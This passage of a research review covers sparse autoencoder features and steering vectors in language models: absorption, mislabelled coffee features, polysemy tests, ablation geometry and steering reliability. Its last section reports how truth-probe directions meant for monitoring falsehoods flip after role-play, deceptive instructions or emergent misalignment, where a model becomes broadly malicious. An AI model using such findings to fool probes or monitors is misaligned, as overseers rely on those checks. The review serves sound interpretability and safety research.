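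Feature absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for mathematics and another for algebra, and the algebra feature's direction already includes what algebra has in common with the rest of mathematics. Training penalizes the autoencoder for using many features at once, so the mathematics feature ends up inactive whenever the algebra feature is active. Someone who reads the mathematics feature's top passages would label it "mathematics", but "mathematics other than algebra" would be more accurate.

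Absorption makes a feature's behavior depend on which other features the dictionary contains, so features for the same concept could have different exceptions in two dictionaries trained on the same model. It also means that the model may still represent a concept when the feature for that concept is inactive. The features that missed Serbian may have been inactive because a more specific feature was active instead, but Karne did not check which features were active.

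### A coffee feature that ignores "coffee"

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested features of Llama 3.1 8B on short phrases they wrote. A layer 18 feature labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" alone. It was active mainly on words that followed "cup of" or "drank", as in "cup of coffee" and "We drank coffee". It was also active on "cup of poison" and "We drank poison".

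This label is too broad because it covers mentions of coffee that don't activate the feature, and too narrow because it leaves out poison, which can activate it. Ronge and colleagues consider the feature too dependent on context to be interpretable, at least with its current description. But a label such as "something that someone drinks or that is in a cup" would fit all of these examples. If this label held up in further tests, the feature would have one meaning that depends on the preceding words, and only the original label would be wrong. Testing a phrase like "drank in the view" would help to show whether the feature responds to drinking or merely to the word "drank".

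Two other coffee features show that dependence on context doesn't have to be a problem for a label:

- A feature in layer 17, labeled as being about coffee and its origins, effects and cultural significance, was active on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". Its response to "Africa" depends entirely on context, in just the way its label would lead one to expect.
- A feature in layer 18, "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on "coffee" in ordinary sentences, on its own and after a string of nonsense words. It was also active on coffee terms in German and Japanese translations of an English passage. Ronge and colleagues tried only one passage in each language, so this is no guarantee that it would do well in a language as rare online as Serbian.

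The researchers also tested whether labels can distinguish between similar features. Layer 18 has five features with labels about coffee. For each feature, they chose ten terms that fit its label especially well, such as "WiFi" and "urban roast bar" for the one about cafés, and compared the rescaled responses of all five features. The feature with the matching label responded most strongly to only two of the five sets of terms. The wine-and-coffee feature responded weakly to its own set, which included "Sauvignon Blanc" and "cold brew", possibly because it needs a mention of drinking and the terms came without one.

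Of the coffee terms tested, only "frappuccino" and "arabica" activated a layer 27 feature labeled "words related to coffee". The feature looks much narrower than its label, though a longer list of terms might reveal some other pattern.

Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand to find out whether such failures are easy to find, and they did not estimate how common the failures are. They found more than 150 features with "coffee" in the label across the model's 32 layers, but examined only a few closely. Their phrases also provide at most a few words of context.

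### The same word in different senses

The opposite test keeps the word the same and changes its meaning. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same sense in both sentences in half the pairs and different senses in the rest, as when "space" refers to outer space in a sentence about astronauts and to a gap in "the space between his teeth".

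They found the feature that was most active on the word in each sentence, and checked whether it was the same feature in both. Two scores summarize the results. Recall is the share of same-sense pairs with the same strongest feature, and specificity is the share of different-sense pairs with different strongest features. Both would be 100% if the strongest feature always corresponded to the word's sense. For three publicly available autoencoders, the results were:

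| Model | Same sense, same strongest feature (recall) | Different senses, different strongest features (specificity) | Different senses, same strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 38% | 62% |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 32% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 30% | 70% |

In Gemma 2 2B, the strongest feature was the same in 74% of pairs where the word had the same sense and in 70% of pairs where it had different senses. With 556 pairs of each kind, this four-point gap could easily be due to chance. The gap in Pythia is the same size. Only GPT-2 small shows a clear effect of word sense, with a gap of 32 points.

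Neither score is informative without the other. Minegishi and colleagues calculate that an autoencoder that activated features at random would have a specificity of almost 100% and a recall close to zero, because two random choices from 24,576 features hardly ever coincide. One autoencoder that they trained on layer 4 of GPT-2 had a recall of over 99%, but the word had the same sense in only half of the pairs with the same strongest feature. Since the word has the same sense in half of all the pairs, the autoencoder's strongest feature must have been the same in nearly every pair, whatever the word meant.

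That result suggests a problem with looking only at the strongest feature. A feature that is highly active on every occurrence of "space" will be the strongest in both sentences, even if a weaker feature for astronomy is active in only one of them. The strongest feature could have a stable meaning, such as "the word 'space'", while other features represent the sense. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest feature may reflect something other than the word's meaning, and suggest comparing the whole set of active features in future work.

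They made one comparison of that kind. For pairs with different senses, the cosine distance between the complete lists of feature activations was larger than the distance between the model's own activations. They conclude that the autoencoder separates the senses better. But anisotropy makes the distances between a model's own activations small whatever the words mean, as Timkey and van Schijndel showed for GPT-2. A better comparison would include pairs with the same sense, to measure how much of the distance is due to meaning.

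Even when the strongest features differ between two sentences, they may not correspond to the word's two senses. Minegishi and colleagues examined some of these features by listing the tokens whose logits each one raises most. For "space", the lists fit the two senses. The list for the astronaut sentence included "flight", "gravity" and "shuttle", while the list for the sentence about teeth included "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated".

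The lists for "ball" are less convincing. For the sense of a formal dance, the top tokens were "oons", "istics" and "oon", and "park" came fifth. The researchers treat "park" as related to a social gathering. But all four tokens complete longer words that begin with "ball", such as "balloons", "ballistics" or "ballpark", so the feature probably helps predict how a word continues. This pair would count as a success because the strongest features differ, even though one of them seems unrelated to dancing.

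In GPT-2, specificity improved from about the sixth of 12 layers onward. It was higher for autoencoders trained on the output of attention than for those trained on the feed-forward step or the residual stream. This fits attention's role in bringing in context, but the attention features did worse on the measure that takes recall into account. Some of the higher specificity may arise because the strongest feature in the attention autoencoders changes more often, whether or not the word's sense changes.

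Larger dictionaries separated the pairs somewhat better. In layer 4 of GPT-2, the share of pairs classified correctly rose from 60% with a dictionary eight times as large as the layer to 67% with one 64 times as large, and then stopped improving. Tian and colleagues found that features in larger dictionaries miss more of the text that resembles their examples. Both results could occur because features become narrower as a dictionary grows, which helps to keep two senses apart but makes each feature less likely to cover everything a short label describes.

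### When a wrong label looks like a change of meaning

Ronge and colleagues tested a feature whose label is about "exposure to hazards or influential experiences". It was active on the word "exposure" in passages about loud noise, new ideas, and adjusting a camera for a sunset. The feature may simply respond to the word in any sense, which would give it one fixed meaning and make the label too narrow. This explanation is simpler than one based on the label, in which the feature means danger in texts about health and light in texts about photography.

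Another feature, in layer 29, has the label "references to coffee", but it was active on "coffin" and inactive on the coffee terms in a long passage about a café. "Coffee" is a single token in this model, and the feature seems to respond to the separate token "coff". Here too, looking at the tokens reveals a link between contexts that appear unrelated.

To find a feature whose meaning really changes with context, researchers could write one label for it from news reports and another from novels, then test each label on both kinds of text. If each label worked only on the kind of text it was written from, and no third label covered both, the feature would be a good candidate. Researchers could start with the pair of features that Sun and colleagues describe in Gemma 2 2B.

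## What removing or adding a feature does in different contexts

The tests on Serbian sentences and coffee phrases measured only which texts activated the features. A feature could be active on exactly the texts its label describes and still affect the model's output differently in each. To test for this, researchers remove the feature's contribution (ablation) or add more of it (steering) and measure how the model's predictions change. They can do the same with neurons.

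### Why the same change can have different effects

Feature $j$ always adds a multiple of the same decoder column, $d_j$, so removing it changes the activation at the autoencoder's own layer along a fixed line, and only the size of the change depends on context.

The change in the logits would also lie along one line if everything after that layer were linear and worked the same way in every text. But later layers contain thresholds. Suppose two neurons in a later layer have the values

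$$\max(0,\; f + a - 1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max(0,\; f + c - 1)$$

where $f$ is 1 if the feature is active, $a$ is 1 if "apple" came earlier in the text, and $c$ is 1 if "car" did. Each variable is otherwise 0. The neuron on the left raises the logit of "apple", and the one on the right raises the logit of "car". In a text with "apple", removing the feature takes the left neuron from 1 to 0 and leaves the right one at 0, so only the logit of "apple" falls. In a text with "car", only the logit of "car" falls. The two changes in the logits are at right angles, although the researcher subtracted the same vector both times.

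Attention can also make the same change to a feature have different effects in different texts. Changing a token's vector changes its query, which affects which earlier tokens it copies from, and those tokens vary from text to text. The model also rescales the residual stream before each step, so subtracting the same vector has less effect when the rest of the stream is large.

### Measuring how much the effects vary

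In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) introduce Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, a method for measuring this variation. They applied it to Gemma 2 2B, using three dictionaries of about 65,000 features each, trained on the residual stream after layer 12. The dictionaries differ in how they limit the number of active features. The ReLU dictionary was trained with a penalty on activity, TopK keeps only the most active features, and Matryoshka Batch TopK also nests smaller dictionaries inside the large one.

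For each feature, the method has six steps:

1. Take a text in which the feature is active, and replace the model's activation at the chosen token with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, $\bar{h}$.
2. Set the feature's value to zero and decode again, which gives $\hat{h}$.
3. Run the rest of the model on each version and subtract the logits: $\Delta = \phi(\hat{h}) - \phi(\bar{h})$, where $\phi$ stands for all the later layers.
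4. Repeat this for up to 64 texts.
5. Divide each $\Delta$ by its length, so that only its direction remains.
6. Compare the directions in pairs.

The baseline is the reconstruction because comparing $\hat{h}$ with the original activation would mix the feature's effect with the autoencoder's errors. A negative entry in $\Delta$ means that removing the feature lowers that token's logit, so the feature had been raising it.

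The main summary is the directed-ray score, which is the average cosine similarity between the effects in different texts. If $v_1, \dots, v_n$ are the normalized effects, then

$$C_{\text{ray}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

A score of 1 means that removing the feature always pushes the logits in the same direction. For the three effects (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the pairs have similarities of 1, 0 and 0, which average to a score of 0.33. If the third effect were (−1, 0), the score would be −0.33, even though all three effects would lie on one line.

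Hoang and colleagues say a feature has a single direction only if it scores at least 0.80. If the exceptions are at right angles to the rest, about 89% of a large set of effects must point the same way to reach that score. When a feature scores lower, they check for other patterns, such as effects that point both ways along one line, form a few separate clusters, or stay within a space of up to eight dimensions. They classify the remaining features as diffuse if their effects spread over many dimensions, and as having undefined geometry if no description fits.

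### Value-like and pointer-like features

Hoang and colleagues distinguish two roles a feature can have, using terms from programming, where a variable can hold either a value or a pointer to where the value is stored. A value-like feature represents the same information in every context. For example, we might expect a feature for Paris to have similar effects in a question about the capital of France, a discussion of European cities and a comparison of tourist destinations.

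A pointer-like feature helps the model perform an operation on whatever the prompt supplies. For example, a copying feature would help the model output "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so it would have to affect different logits even though its function would be the same.

To find value-like features, the researchers used prompts such as "The city of Paris is located in the country of". They used a search procedure to select features that, when swapped with those from a prompt about Tokyo, made the model answer "Japan" without changing its answers about the city's language and continent.

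They looked for pointer-like features in four tasks. In one, the model reads random words and has to output the word that followed the same sequence earlier. Another attaches arbitrary labels to trigger words, so that "produce" and "smell" together call for the answer "find". The other two use invented categories ("Every storpist is a stopin") and translation, which also requires vocabulary learned in training. They kept features that were active just before the answer in at least 90% of a task's examples.

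| Features | Number tested | Single direction | Both ways along a line, or clusters | Other low-dimensional pattern | Diffuse | Undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, all dictionaries | 239 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 74 | 159 |
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 12 | 1,078 | 1,860 | 4,760 |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 11 | 424 | 277 | 441 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 3 | 530 | 452 | 759 |

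The 239 pointer-like selections include fewer than 239 distinct features, because some features qualified in several tasks. Of these selections, 159 had undefined geometry. Of the other 80, 74 were diffuse and only three had a single direction. This is what one would expect if the features help to copy or look up something that changes with the prompt.

More surprisingly, value-like features also almost never had a single direction. Only 5 of 7,715 did in the ReLU dictionary, 14 of 1,167 in TopK and 6 of 1,750 in Matryoshka. But their effects stayed within a few dimensions more often, in 14% to 36% of cases, and Hoang and colleagues conclude that they have more structured effects.

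Part of that difference may come from the number of texts. The method required at least eight usable texts per feature. Eight effects can't span more than eight dimensions, so under the published thresholds, a feature tested in exactly eight texts would count as low-dimensional even if all eight effects were at right angles to each other. Between 40% and 59% of the value-like features the search selected had fewer than eight usable texts, so many of the rest probably had only a few more than eight. The pointer-like features were active in nearly every example of their tasks, so they could easily be tested in all 64 texts.

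The search for value-like features was also very broad. It selected 12,900 features, about a fifth of the ReLU dictionary, and it is hard to believe that so much of a general-purpose dictionary is about which country a city is in. The results therefore don't rule out a steady effect from a feature clearly dedicated to Paris.

### Important features without a fixed effect

A scattered effect could mean that a feature does nothing important. To check this, Hoang and colleagues removed all the features selected for a task at once and measured the model's accuracy on prompts it had previously answered correctly. In the trigger-word task, removing nine TopK features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average, across 20 such sets. The selected features mattered more than their matched controls in all 12 combinations of task and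 dictionary, though in the ReLU dictionary, removing the five copying features lowered accuracy by only 4.3 percentage points.

None of those nine features had a single direction. Five had undefined geometry, three were diffuse, and the effects of one stayed within a few dimensions. No list of output tokens could describe what they contribute. But a description of their function, such as "helps find the label that the prompt attached to these words", might hold in every prompt. The experiment removed all nine features together, so it can't confirm such a description for any one of them.

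The directed-ray score can also miss a consistent effect on the token of interest, because it weights all of the roughly 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary equally. Suppose removing a feature always lowers the logit of "France" by 3 and changes every other logit by 0.01, up or down at random. The squared changes add up to 9 for "France" and 25.6 for the rest. The effects in two contexts would then have a similarity of only about 0.26, so the feature would fail the test.

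The study covers one layer of one small model, with at most 64 texts per feature, and its categories depend on thresholds the researchers chose. Many features fell into none of the defined categories. The study provides strong evidence that features in this setting rarely have a single fixed effect on all the logits, but weaker evidence about how often a feature's role itself changes.

### Features tied to one token

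Removing single-token features has steadier effects. Each of these features is active on one vocabulary item and its variants, such as the capitalized form, so the obvious logit to check is that token's. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed such features in seven combinations of model and dictionary, with 208 layers in total. They measured the change in the token's logit wherever the feature was active in 4,096 short web texts, then averaged the results for each feature. In 178 of the 208 layers, the logit fell significantly more than when they removed other features with similar activation strength.

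Removing features from later layers had a larger effect on the logit. With the GemmaScope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, the average change was −0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.26 in the last. Removing features from early layers caused more total disruption in the layers that followed, although some of this is expected because an early layer has more layers after it.

An average can hide variation between contexts. A mean change of −0.26 could come from a change of −0.52 in half the texts and none in the other half. The selection method also favored the result, because the researchers chose features whose decoder columns point toward the token's own vector. In Gemma, a token's input and output vectors are the same, so adding such a column tends to raise that token's logit directly. The effect was still significant in eight of nine comparisons with features that were similarly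 aligned with a token.

Cho, Wu and colleagues also found that other parts of the model can compensate for a missing feature. After removing a feature, they used the activations at that layer to estimate the token's rank among the model's predictions. With the LlamaScope dictionaries, the rank stayed within twice its original value for 96% to 98% of features, compared with 62% to 71% for GemmaScope on Gemma 2. These dictionaries belong to different models, but the choice of dictionary also mattered within Gemma 3 1B, where the figure was 91% with GemmaScope and 68% with BatchTopK.

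Ablation results are harder to interpret when the model can compensate for the missing feature. *Many Are My Names* (2026) notes that removing one feature can understate its role, because other features may carry the same information and the model may recover it from other tokens. A feature that seems important in one text and irrelevant in another may therefore have the same role in both, with a backup available only in the second.

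### Reading a feature's role from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe features without running the model on any text. They compare the feature's weights with the vectors for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\ell_{\text{in}} = w_{\text{enc}}W_E^{\top}, \qquad \ell_{\text{out}} = \text{Norm}(d_j)\,W_U$$

Here $w_{\text{enc}}$ holds the feature's encoder weights, $W_E$ holds the tokens' input vectors, and $W_U$ holds their output vectors. High values in $\ell_{\text{in}}$ predict which tokens activate the feature, and high values in $\ell_{\text{out}}$ predict which logits it raises. For one feature in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, the top output tokens are "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and similar words.

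In the two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of features had a coherent list of output tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost none did in the early layers, but more than half did in the last. Many early features in Llama had coherent lists of input tokens instead.

These descriptions are context-free because they depend only on weights, which are the same for every text. To check them, Liu and Deng took 100 features with coherent output lists from each of several layers and paired each with a comparable feature without a coherent list. They removed each feature and measured the change in the logit of its top token. The change was larger for the feature with the coherent list in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median changes were 0.8 to 7.1 for features with coherent lists and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others.

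The ablation tests used only the passage that activated each feature most. Ablation subtracts the most there, so the effect is likely to be larger than usual. The comparison also used only the size of each logit change, not its direction. The results are good evidence that the weights identify tokens a feature can affect, but they don't show how much the effect varies across contexts.

The weights can also show a feature's role in attention. Liu and Deng pass each decoder column through the next layer's query weights to predict whether the feature changes which earlier tokens the current token attends to, and through its key weights to predict whether the feature changes how much attention the current token receives from later ones. Removing features with a strong query role changed the predicted attention pattern 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing comparable features, based on the median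 for each layer.

A feature of this kind might act like a pointer, redirecting attention in the same way in every text, while the logits it affects depend on which tokens the attention step copies from. This is only a conjecture, because the two studies selected their features in different ways.

### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, propose that some features mainly detect patterns in the input, while others mainly influence what the model writes. For each feature, they take the 20 tokens whose logits its decoder column raises most. The feature's input score is the share of its top-activating tokens that are among those 20.

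For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the best-ranked token on the list becomes. If this token has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, they calculate

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

with and without the amplification, and subtract.

A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. It is active on forms of the word "primary", which are also its top output tokens. But when the researchers amplified it strongly, the model mostly repeated "school", as if continuing from the word "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its top output tokens are forms of "hair", and amplifying it moderately made the model write about a girl whose hair was a mess.

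Arad and colleagues found that few of the features they sampled had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in the first half of the model, output scores were high in roughly the last third, and both were low in between. Hoang and colleagues studied a layer about halfway through the model, where Arad and colleagues found little direct influence on the output. Later layers might contain more features with a single direction.

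Arad and colleagues report that steering improved two- to threefold once they discarded features with low output scores. Much of that gain is relative to an earlier study's published results. On the same benchmark, filtering raised their own average combined score for concept, fluency and following instructions from 0.29 to 0.55 in layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 in layer 31. The filtered averages also leave out the concepts whose features failed the test. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) supports the broader point that the features whose activity correlates best with a behavior are often not the best ones for steering it.

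The output score can't show whether a feature's effect depends on context, because it uses a single prompt.

The information in a feature's value can be a poor guide to the feature's effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads truthfulness from the activations of Gemma 2 9B Instruct. Only about 12% of the features most aligned with the probe were also among those the model's answers were most sensitive to. Removing features from this overlap reversed up to 27% of the model's "True" or "False" answers, compared with 6% for an equal number of features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features.

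The overlapping features also affected answers in a consistent direction. Across 800 statements, removing 16 of these features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True". The statements covered varied subjects, including cities, inventors and chemical elements, but the task was always the same, and the researchers measured only the balance between two logits. An effect can be consistent by that measure even if the other logits change differently from one statement to the next.

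### Steering that works on some prompts and not others

Ablation can test a feature only where it is active, because there is nothing to remove elsewhere. Steering can test a feature in any text, but it may put the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) amplified and suppressed 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, as its label suggests. But it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration increased them by only 3.9%. The anti-abortion feature did not appear to be active in texts about immigration, so reading the passages that activate it would not have revealed this effect.

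Amplifying a feature that is active on discussions of gender bias increased the model's measured gender bias by 10% and its age bias by 13%. The feature's label described a topic, and a reader could easily have assumed that amplifying it would make the model less biased. Anthropic sampled only ten answers per question, so small differences may be noise.

These figures are averages over many questions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, examined the effect of steering on individual questions. They used steering vectors, which are directions computed from examples, rather than dictionary features. The vector for a behavior is the average difference between the model's activations when it gives an answer that shows the behavior and when it gives one that doesn't. The study covered 40 sets of multiple-choice questions and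 two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B.

For each question, the researchers added the vector at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and recorded the gap between the logits of the two answers:

$$m = \text{logit}(y_+) - \text{logit}(y_-)$$

where $y_+$ is the answer that shows the behavior. They call the slope of the line that best fits these gaps the steerability. If the gap rises steadily from −1 to 2 over this range, the steerability is 1. A negative value means that steering has the opposite of its intended effect.

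Steerability varied widely between questions about the same behavior. In several sets, it was negative for almost half the questions. Some of the variation depended on whether the intended answer was "A" or "B", or "Yes" or "No", even though the researchers had balanced these options when they computed the vectors. The answer format explained much of the variation for some behaviors and little for others.

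When a vector has the opposite of its intended effect in a prompt, it may combine the intended behavior with a preference for one answer format, and that preference may determine the result. In that case, the vector's description was wrong from the start. A reversed effect therefore doesn't show that the direction means the opposite in that prompt.

Steering often carried over to prompts with added instructions to show or avoid the behavior. Across behaviors, steerability with the original prompts correlated with steerability with the changed prompts at 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. These correlations compare whole sets of questions, so they show that behaviors that are easy to steer tend to stay easy to steer, not that each question responds in the same way. The changes were also limited to short instructions, so they provide little evidence about steering at different points in a long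 conversation.

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied how the reliability of steering vectors relates to the examples used to build them. Each example gives a difference between activations, and the vector is the average of these differences. Across 36 sets of questions in one model, steering was more reliable for behaviors whose examples gave similar differences. This is only a correlation, but it offers a way to spot an unreliable vector before using it. Braun suggests that steering fails when no single direction represents the behavior well. Vectors built from different styles of prompt pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well, so a behavior need not have one correct direction.

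Later studies have looked at prompts that resist steering. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of its prompts hardly responded at normal steering strengths. A much higher strength almost always changed the logits but often made the text incoherent or irrelevant.

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the most common kind of failure occurred when the prompt's activation already lay on the opposite side of the steering direction (30% to 90%, depending on the family of concepts being steered). The paper's interpretation is that the model doesn't represent the concept for that prompt. But the vector might also have the same effect as elsewhere and fail to change the top prediction only because the activation started too far from the target.

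Even when steering achieves its purpose, its side effects can depend on context. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* tested interventions that make models less likely to refuse harmless requests. These interventions largely preserved general abilities and related behaviors on familiar kinds of input, but did not preserve the related behaviors when the inputs changed.

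## How represented truth and other concepts shift during a conversation

The steering studies used short prompts, so they don't show whether a direction keeps its meaning over a long conversation. This matters for monitoring because, if one direction in a chat model reliably separated true statements from false ones, a developer could watch it and interrupt the model when it was about to state a falsehood. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such a direction in Gemma 3 27B and followed it from turn to turn.

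### A "factuality" direction and its margin

The researchers prepared sets of yes/no questions. Some were general, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and others concerned the topic of one conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences). They balanced the sets so that "yes" and "no" were correct equally often. Otherwise, a classifier could succeed just by telling the two words apart.

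The researchers gave the model each question with both possible answers already filled in, and recorded the residual stream at the answer token. This let them see how the model represents even an answer that it would never give itself. They then trained a logistic regression to predict whether an answer to a general question was correct. The regression multiplies each coordinate of the activation by a weight and adds up the results, and these weights define the direction.

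If $\phi(q,a)$ is the classifier's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a_i^{+}$ and $a_i^{-}$ are the correct and incorrect answers to question $i$, then

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right]$$

Suppose "No" scores 3 on the question about sound and "Yes" scores −2, so the question adds 5 to the margin. If the two scores later swap, it adds −5. A negative margin means that the direction mostly ranks wrong answers as more factual than right ones. Anything that shifts both scores equally leaves the margin unchanged.

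### Opposite day

In the first test, a user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples follow, for which the researchers wrote the model's replies. In one reply, all the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica, and in the other, the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun.

The announcement alone brought the readings for right and wrong answers closer together, and after the examples their order had reversed. An "ethics" direction, found in the same way, also reversed. Qwen3 14B showed both reversals, though less cleanly.

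The direction may have represented the expected answer rather than the true one, since developers train chat models to answer accurately and the two usually coincide. To separate them, Lampinen and colleagues retrained the classifier on general questions asked both with no earlier text and after the opposite-day prompt, counting the true answer as correct in both cases. The new direction still distinguished true from false answers after the opposite-day prompt, and they used it for the conversations that followed.

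Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, found a related change in sparse autoencoder features. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge statements about cities after telling it to be truthful, telling it to be deceptive, or giving it a neutral instruction. Average feature activations were similar under the truthful and neutral instructions but changed sharply under the deceptive one, mainly around layers 10 to 15. Some of those features may be responding only to words in the instruction, such as "dishonest".

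### Conversations that flip one topic

Lampinen and colleagues next used two longer conversations, neither of which Gemma had produced. One was a published exchange about whether a model is conscious. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. They replayed each script as if Gemma had written the model's part, and asked their questions at different points.

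The table gives the share of questions that Gemma itself answered correctly:

| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

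Similarly, along the refitted direction, the margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. The chakras result is clearer than the result on whether a language model could have experiences, because people disagree about that question and the study had to count one answer as true.

General facts appear stable partly because the researchers chose the layer in part by how well the classifier handled general questions in these same conversations. But the contrast between general and topical questions also held in other layers, from about a third of the way through the model onward. With contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction without using the correct answers, accuracy even on general facts was often worse than chance after a long conversation.

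Replies that Gemma wrote itself had much the same effect as scripted ones. When the researchers sent it nearly the same user messages about consciousness, the margin for that topic again became negative. The shift was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little reliable change, possibly because the smaller model makes less use of earlier text.

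Three variations changed the part that the model plays:

- In a script where two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, the readings swung back and forth, depending on which side Gemma was playing.
- At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the user asks for a review and the model criticizes its earlier answers. The margin for questions about chakras moved back toward the correct answers but did not become positive. Unexpectedly, the margin for general facts shrank, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.
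- When the model's reply was a science fiction story that the user had requested, the readings changed much less. A story about a civilization inside the sun had almost no effect. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name had a little more.

In a separate steering experiment, the researchers found a direction at the token just before the answer that predicted whether the true answer was "yes", and amplified it. With no earlier text, this made the model more likely to say "yes". After the chakras conversation, it made the model more likely to say "no" to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, it had roughly its usual effect on questions about consciousness. This was a different direction at a different token, so the result doesn't establish what the factuality direction does. Steering can also have the opposite of the intended effect on short prompts,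 so a reversal alone doesn't show that a long conversation caused it.

### Three readings of a flipped direction

Suppose that the direction ranks "Yes" below "No" on a question about chakras at the start of a conversation and above it at the end. There are at least three ways to understand this, and they make different predictions:

- The direction changed meaning. It stood for factuality at the start and for something else at the end. If the change applied to the whole conversation, general facts should flip too, and later layers should respond to the direction differently.
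- The direction always meant something else, such as what fits the current role. In ordinary contexts this coincides with the truth. The readings should then follow changes of role, in both directions, and a better label should cover every turn.
- The model's represented beliefs changed, while the direction kept its meaning. Other signs of belief should change as well, so the model should defend the new claim when challenged and reason from it.

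After the chakras script, the same direction still ranks answers about general facts, such as physics, correctly, but it reverses the ranking of answers about chakras. This is evidence against a change in the direction's meaning across the whole conversation. If its meaning did change, the change would have to depend on the question's topic as well as the turn.

The argument between two copies favors the role reading. Beliefs might change once over a conversation, but it would be strange for them to change back whenever the other speaker had a turn. Lampinen and colleagues prefer this reading too, and they also cite the similar results from replayed and live conversations. But those results fit a change of belief about as well, because a replayed script could mislead a model just as its own replies could. The weak effect of stories doesn't separate the two readings either, because a story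 that is plainly fiction gives the model neither a role nor a reason to change what it represents as true.

The refitted direction still favors the true answer on opposite day, when the prompt calls for the false one. This rules out one version of the role reading, in which the direction tracks whichever answer the prompt calls for. But someone playing the opposite-day game doesn't mean the false things they say, whereas the character in the chakras conversation is sincere. A direction that tracked what the current speaker would sincerely claim would therefore flip on chakras but not on opposite day. It also wouldn't flip on physics, since nothing in the script requires the character to deny that space is silent.

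The incomplete recovery after the self-criticism fits this less well, because a critic who rejects the chakra claims should sincerely deny them. Earlier turns may still have an effect after the role has changed. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's past behavior in a conversation biases what it does next. Across three model families, this bias correlated strongly with how consistent the model's hidden representations were from one turn to the next.

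If the role reading is right, the direction may have had one meaning all along, and only the label "factuality" was wrong. But a developer who used the direction as a lie detector would still see the chakra claims classified as true.

### Personas and other truth probes

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested the role and belief readings in a different setting. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin. For each, they wrote false statements the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and false statements on similar topics the character would have rejected. They scored both kinds with a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements.

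Truth probes do not simply track what the current speaker would claim. A prompt was enough to make the model identify as Darwin every time, and the probe then rated Darwin's false beliefs above other falsehoods. But it still rated them far closer to those falsehoods than to truths.

A more intensive method of character training had a larger effect than ordinary training on in-character answers. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one, ordinary training raised the represented truth of the characters' false beliefs by only 0.05, and the trained model defended such a belief 14% of the time when a user expressed doubt. The more intensive method raised it by 0.12, and the model defended the beliefs 62% of the time.

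The largest shift came from emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model malicious much more broadly. False statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities rose by 0.28. Across all categories tested, the model defended its false claims 56% of the time and reasoned from them 82% of the time. The belief reading predicts this kind of agreement between probe and behavior. Lampinen and colleagues did not test whether Gemma would defend the chakra claims or draw conclusions from them.

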